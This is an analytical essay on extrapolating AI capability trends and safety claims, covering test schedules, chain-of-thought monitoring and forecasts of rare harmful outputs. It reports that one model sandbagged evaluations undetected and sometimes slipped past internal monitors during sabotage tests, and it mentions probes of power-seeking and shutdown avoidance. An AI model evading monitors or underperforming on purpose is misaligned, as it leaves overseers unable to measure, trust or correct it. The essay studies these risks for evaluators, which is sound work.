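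Other data support the acceleration but give different rates. Lyptus Research tested AI systems on offensive hacking with help from ten security professionals. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024 from METR's 80% horizons on software tasks.

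Choosing an 80% success rate also affects the margin. METR found that reasonable alternatives to its success curve lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% but raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. If an evaluator relies on an 80% horizon, the model might therefore be up to one doubling closer to the threshold than the published figure implies.

### When to test again

Developers' safety frameworks have often used this kind of margin to decide when to test models. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, also from 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

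At the growth rates Alexander compiled, effective compute would grow 10.7-fold a year, so the interval between tests would be about 107 days under a twofold rule, 213 under a fourfold rule and 276 under a sixfold rule. At the fastest rate, METR's horizons could double 2.4 times in 213 days, which means they could grow more than fivefold between tests under the fourfold rule. If algorithmic efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year rather than threefold, the fourfold interval lengthens to about 300 days. The timing of tests under a compute trigger therefore depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is one of the least certain numbers in AI forecasting.

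A calendar limit avoids that problem and also catches gains from better tools and fine-tuning. But the limit has to shorten when progress speeds up, and Anthropic's 2024 revision lengthened it from three months to six. At an 89-day doubling time, six months is about two doublings.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026, centres on Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra and similar models now have to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them internally. Testing before internal use is safer than waiting for public release, since a stolen or misused model can do damage before then.

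Testing before each new model can still miss capability gains between versions of the same model. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview in simulated attacks on company networks. The later version completed the attacks on both networks, including one that no system had completed before. AISI concluded that its estimate of what AI can do can change noticeably with an updated version of the same model.

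METR has moved towards assessing each developer as a whole. In its November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) planned to do this periodically, using extrapolation alongside tests and evidence from real use. These assessments can include unreleased systems, which tests of a single public model leave out.

A schedule doesn't help much once systems solve nearly every task in the test. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that Opus 4.6 posed little risk of automating research because the model couldn't easily replace entry-level researchers. METR's review found that most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated, so this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Their judgement may have been sound, but a survey of that kind provides no trend to extrapolate and no backtest to estimate its error.

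### Capability claims and behaviour claims

Besides claims about what a system can do, many safety arguments assume that it will stay within its instructions, or that people will notice if it doesn't. A forecasting model that retrodicts time horizons well provides no evidence for either assumption. METR regards limited capability as the more important safeguard against catastrophic loss of control for now, but expects alignment to matter more as systems improve. As a capability claim nears its expiry date, developers will have to rely more on claims about behaviour.

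One such claim is that people can monitor a system by reading its chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. In March 2026, OpenAI was encouraged to find that GPT-5.4 had difficulty deliberately manipulating its reasoning, according to gentic.news' *OpenAI's New Safety Metric Reveals AI Models Struggle to Control Their Own* (2026). Six months later, according to Forkast, GPT-6 Astra scored 60.9% on OpenAI's measure of how well a model can control its reasoning text, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

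OpenAI said in September that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and it stressed that the evidence came largely from tests where the model was told to evade monitoring.

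Other measures of behaviour also improved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour about half as often as they flagged GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower count may well reflect better alignment, but METR had warned in June that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could also mean that models had learned to avoid detection. METR said evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to tell the difference.

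Part of the risk comes from design choices that no one could predict from a capability curve. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation between words. The experts Fortune (2026) interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning. Gizmodo notes that some OpenAI researchers had already co-written a paper in 2025 that called monitoring a model's reasoning "fragile".

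A trend can still help with the narrower question of how much a model can do without writing down its reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured this on 43 benchmarks. Without visible reasoning, systems such as GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes, and that horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019. If harmful plans needed an hour of human-equivalent thought, the trend would take more than four years to reach that level. This argument uses a capability claim to support a claim about behaviour, and a new architecture could end the trend abruptly.

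Capability forecasts also depend on safety claims. METR's bound for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max assumed that the model wasn't hiding its abilities, an assumption METR based partly on the model's reasoning text and OpenAI's assurances. If models can underperform undetected, a measured horizon might be too low, and any date calculated from it might be wrong.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Researchers can backtest some forecasts of behaviour, at least for a single model. A developer might test a few thousand requests before release, while users send billions. If each request has a one-in-a-million chance of producing dangerous instructions, the chance of seeing them at least once is 0.1% in 1,000 tests and 63% in a million requests.

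Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated such risks before the failures appeared. Instead of recording only whether a request succeeded, they measured p, the probability that it would produce the harmful output. They then converted p to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

In the extreme tail of many distributions, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line:

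log(1 ÷ n) = aψ + b

Here ψ is the score that one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in a small test, then extended the line to estimate the score of the worst request among many more.

To check the method, the researchers generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 requests and used it to predict the probability for the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. Among misuse forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were that close.

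The remaining errors were large, averaging 1.7 orders of magnitude across all settings, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped distribution of scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. Underestimates are the dangerous kind of error, so a developer would need to add a safety margin, which the main method doesn't supply.

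Jones and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They varied its system prompt (the standing instructions that set its role) and used a small set of prompts to predict the highest probability of a harmful choice across a much larger set. The predictions were off by an average of 5 percentage points, and by 14 on questions where no prompt in the small set had made the harmful choice more likely than not. A model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does with real tools.

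The forecasts cover up to 1,000 times as many requests of the same kind, but the researchers didn't test what happens when the kind of request changes, as it does when attackers adapt to a model's defences or users find new applications. The method also doesn't apply to the next model, so a claim based on it should expire when the developer changes the model or when use shifts noticeably.

### What a claim should state

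An extrapolated safety claim is much easier to check if whoever makes it states five things at the start. The table lists them for the 40-hour example, as of Opus 4.5's release, using METR's later figures.

| What to state | In the example |
|---|---|
| Threshold | A 50% horizon of 40 hours on METR's revised suite, with results shown for cheating counted as failure and as success |
| Growth range | One doubling every 89 to 207 days, starting from 320 minutes |
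| Backtest error | A trend ending at Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicted 320 minutes 147 days too late |
| Expiry date | Late April 2026 |
| Cancelling observation | Any system, released or internal, with a horizon above the 89-day trend |

The expiry date is the 210-day deadline minus 60 days to allow for unreleased systems. Subtracting the backtest error of 147 days from the middle estimate of 381 days gives a similar deadline of 234 days. A claim about behaviour would need different observations to cancel it, such as a new architecture or a drop in monitorability.

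In this example, the observation that cancelled the claim would have come after 88 days, well before the expiry date. When METR added Opus 4.6 to its tracker on 20 February 2026, the 89-day trend had reached about 10.6 hours, and Opus 4.6's corrected horizon was 12 hours. This could have been a false alarm, since the horizon fell to about seven hours without the public tasks, but reassessing the claim would have done far less harm than missing a real change of pace.

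The evaluator would then have trouble telling whether a model had crossed the 40-hour threshold, which is far above the 16 hours that the suite can measure reliably. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol's measured horizon was above or below 40 hours depending on how cheating was counted. One remedy is to set a warning level that the suite can measure, such as 10 hours. That is two doublings below 40 hours, which at the fastest rate gives 178 days' notice, or 118 after allowing for unreleased systems. Either period would be too short if the safeguards take six months to build.
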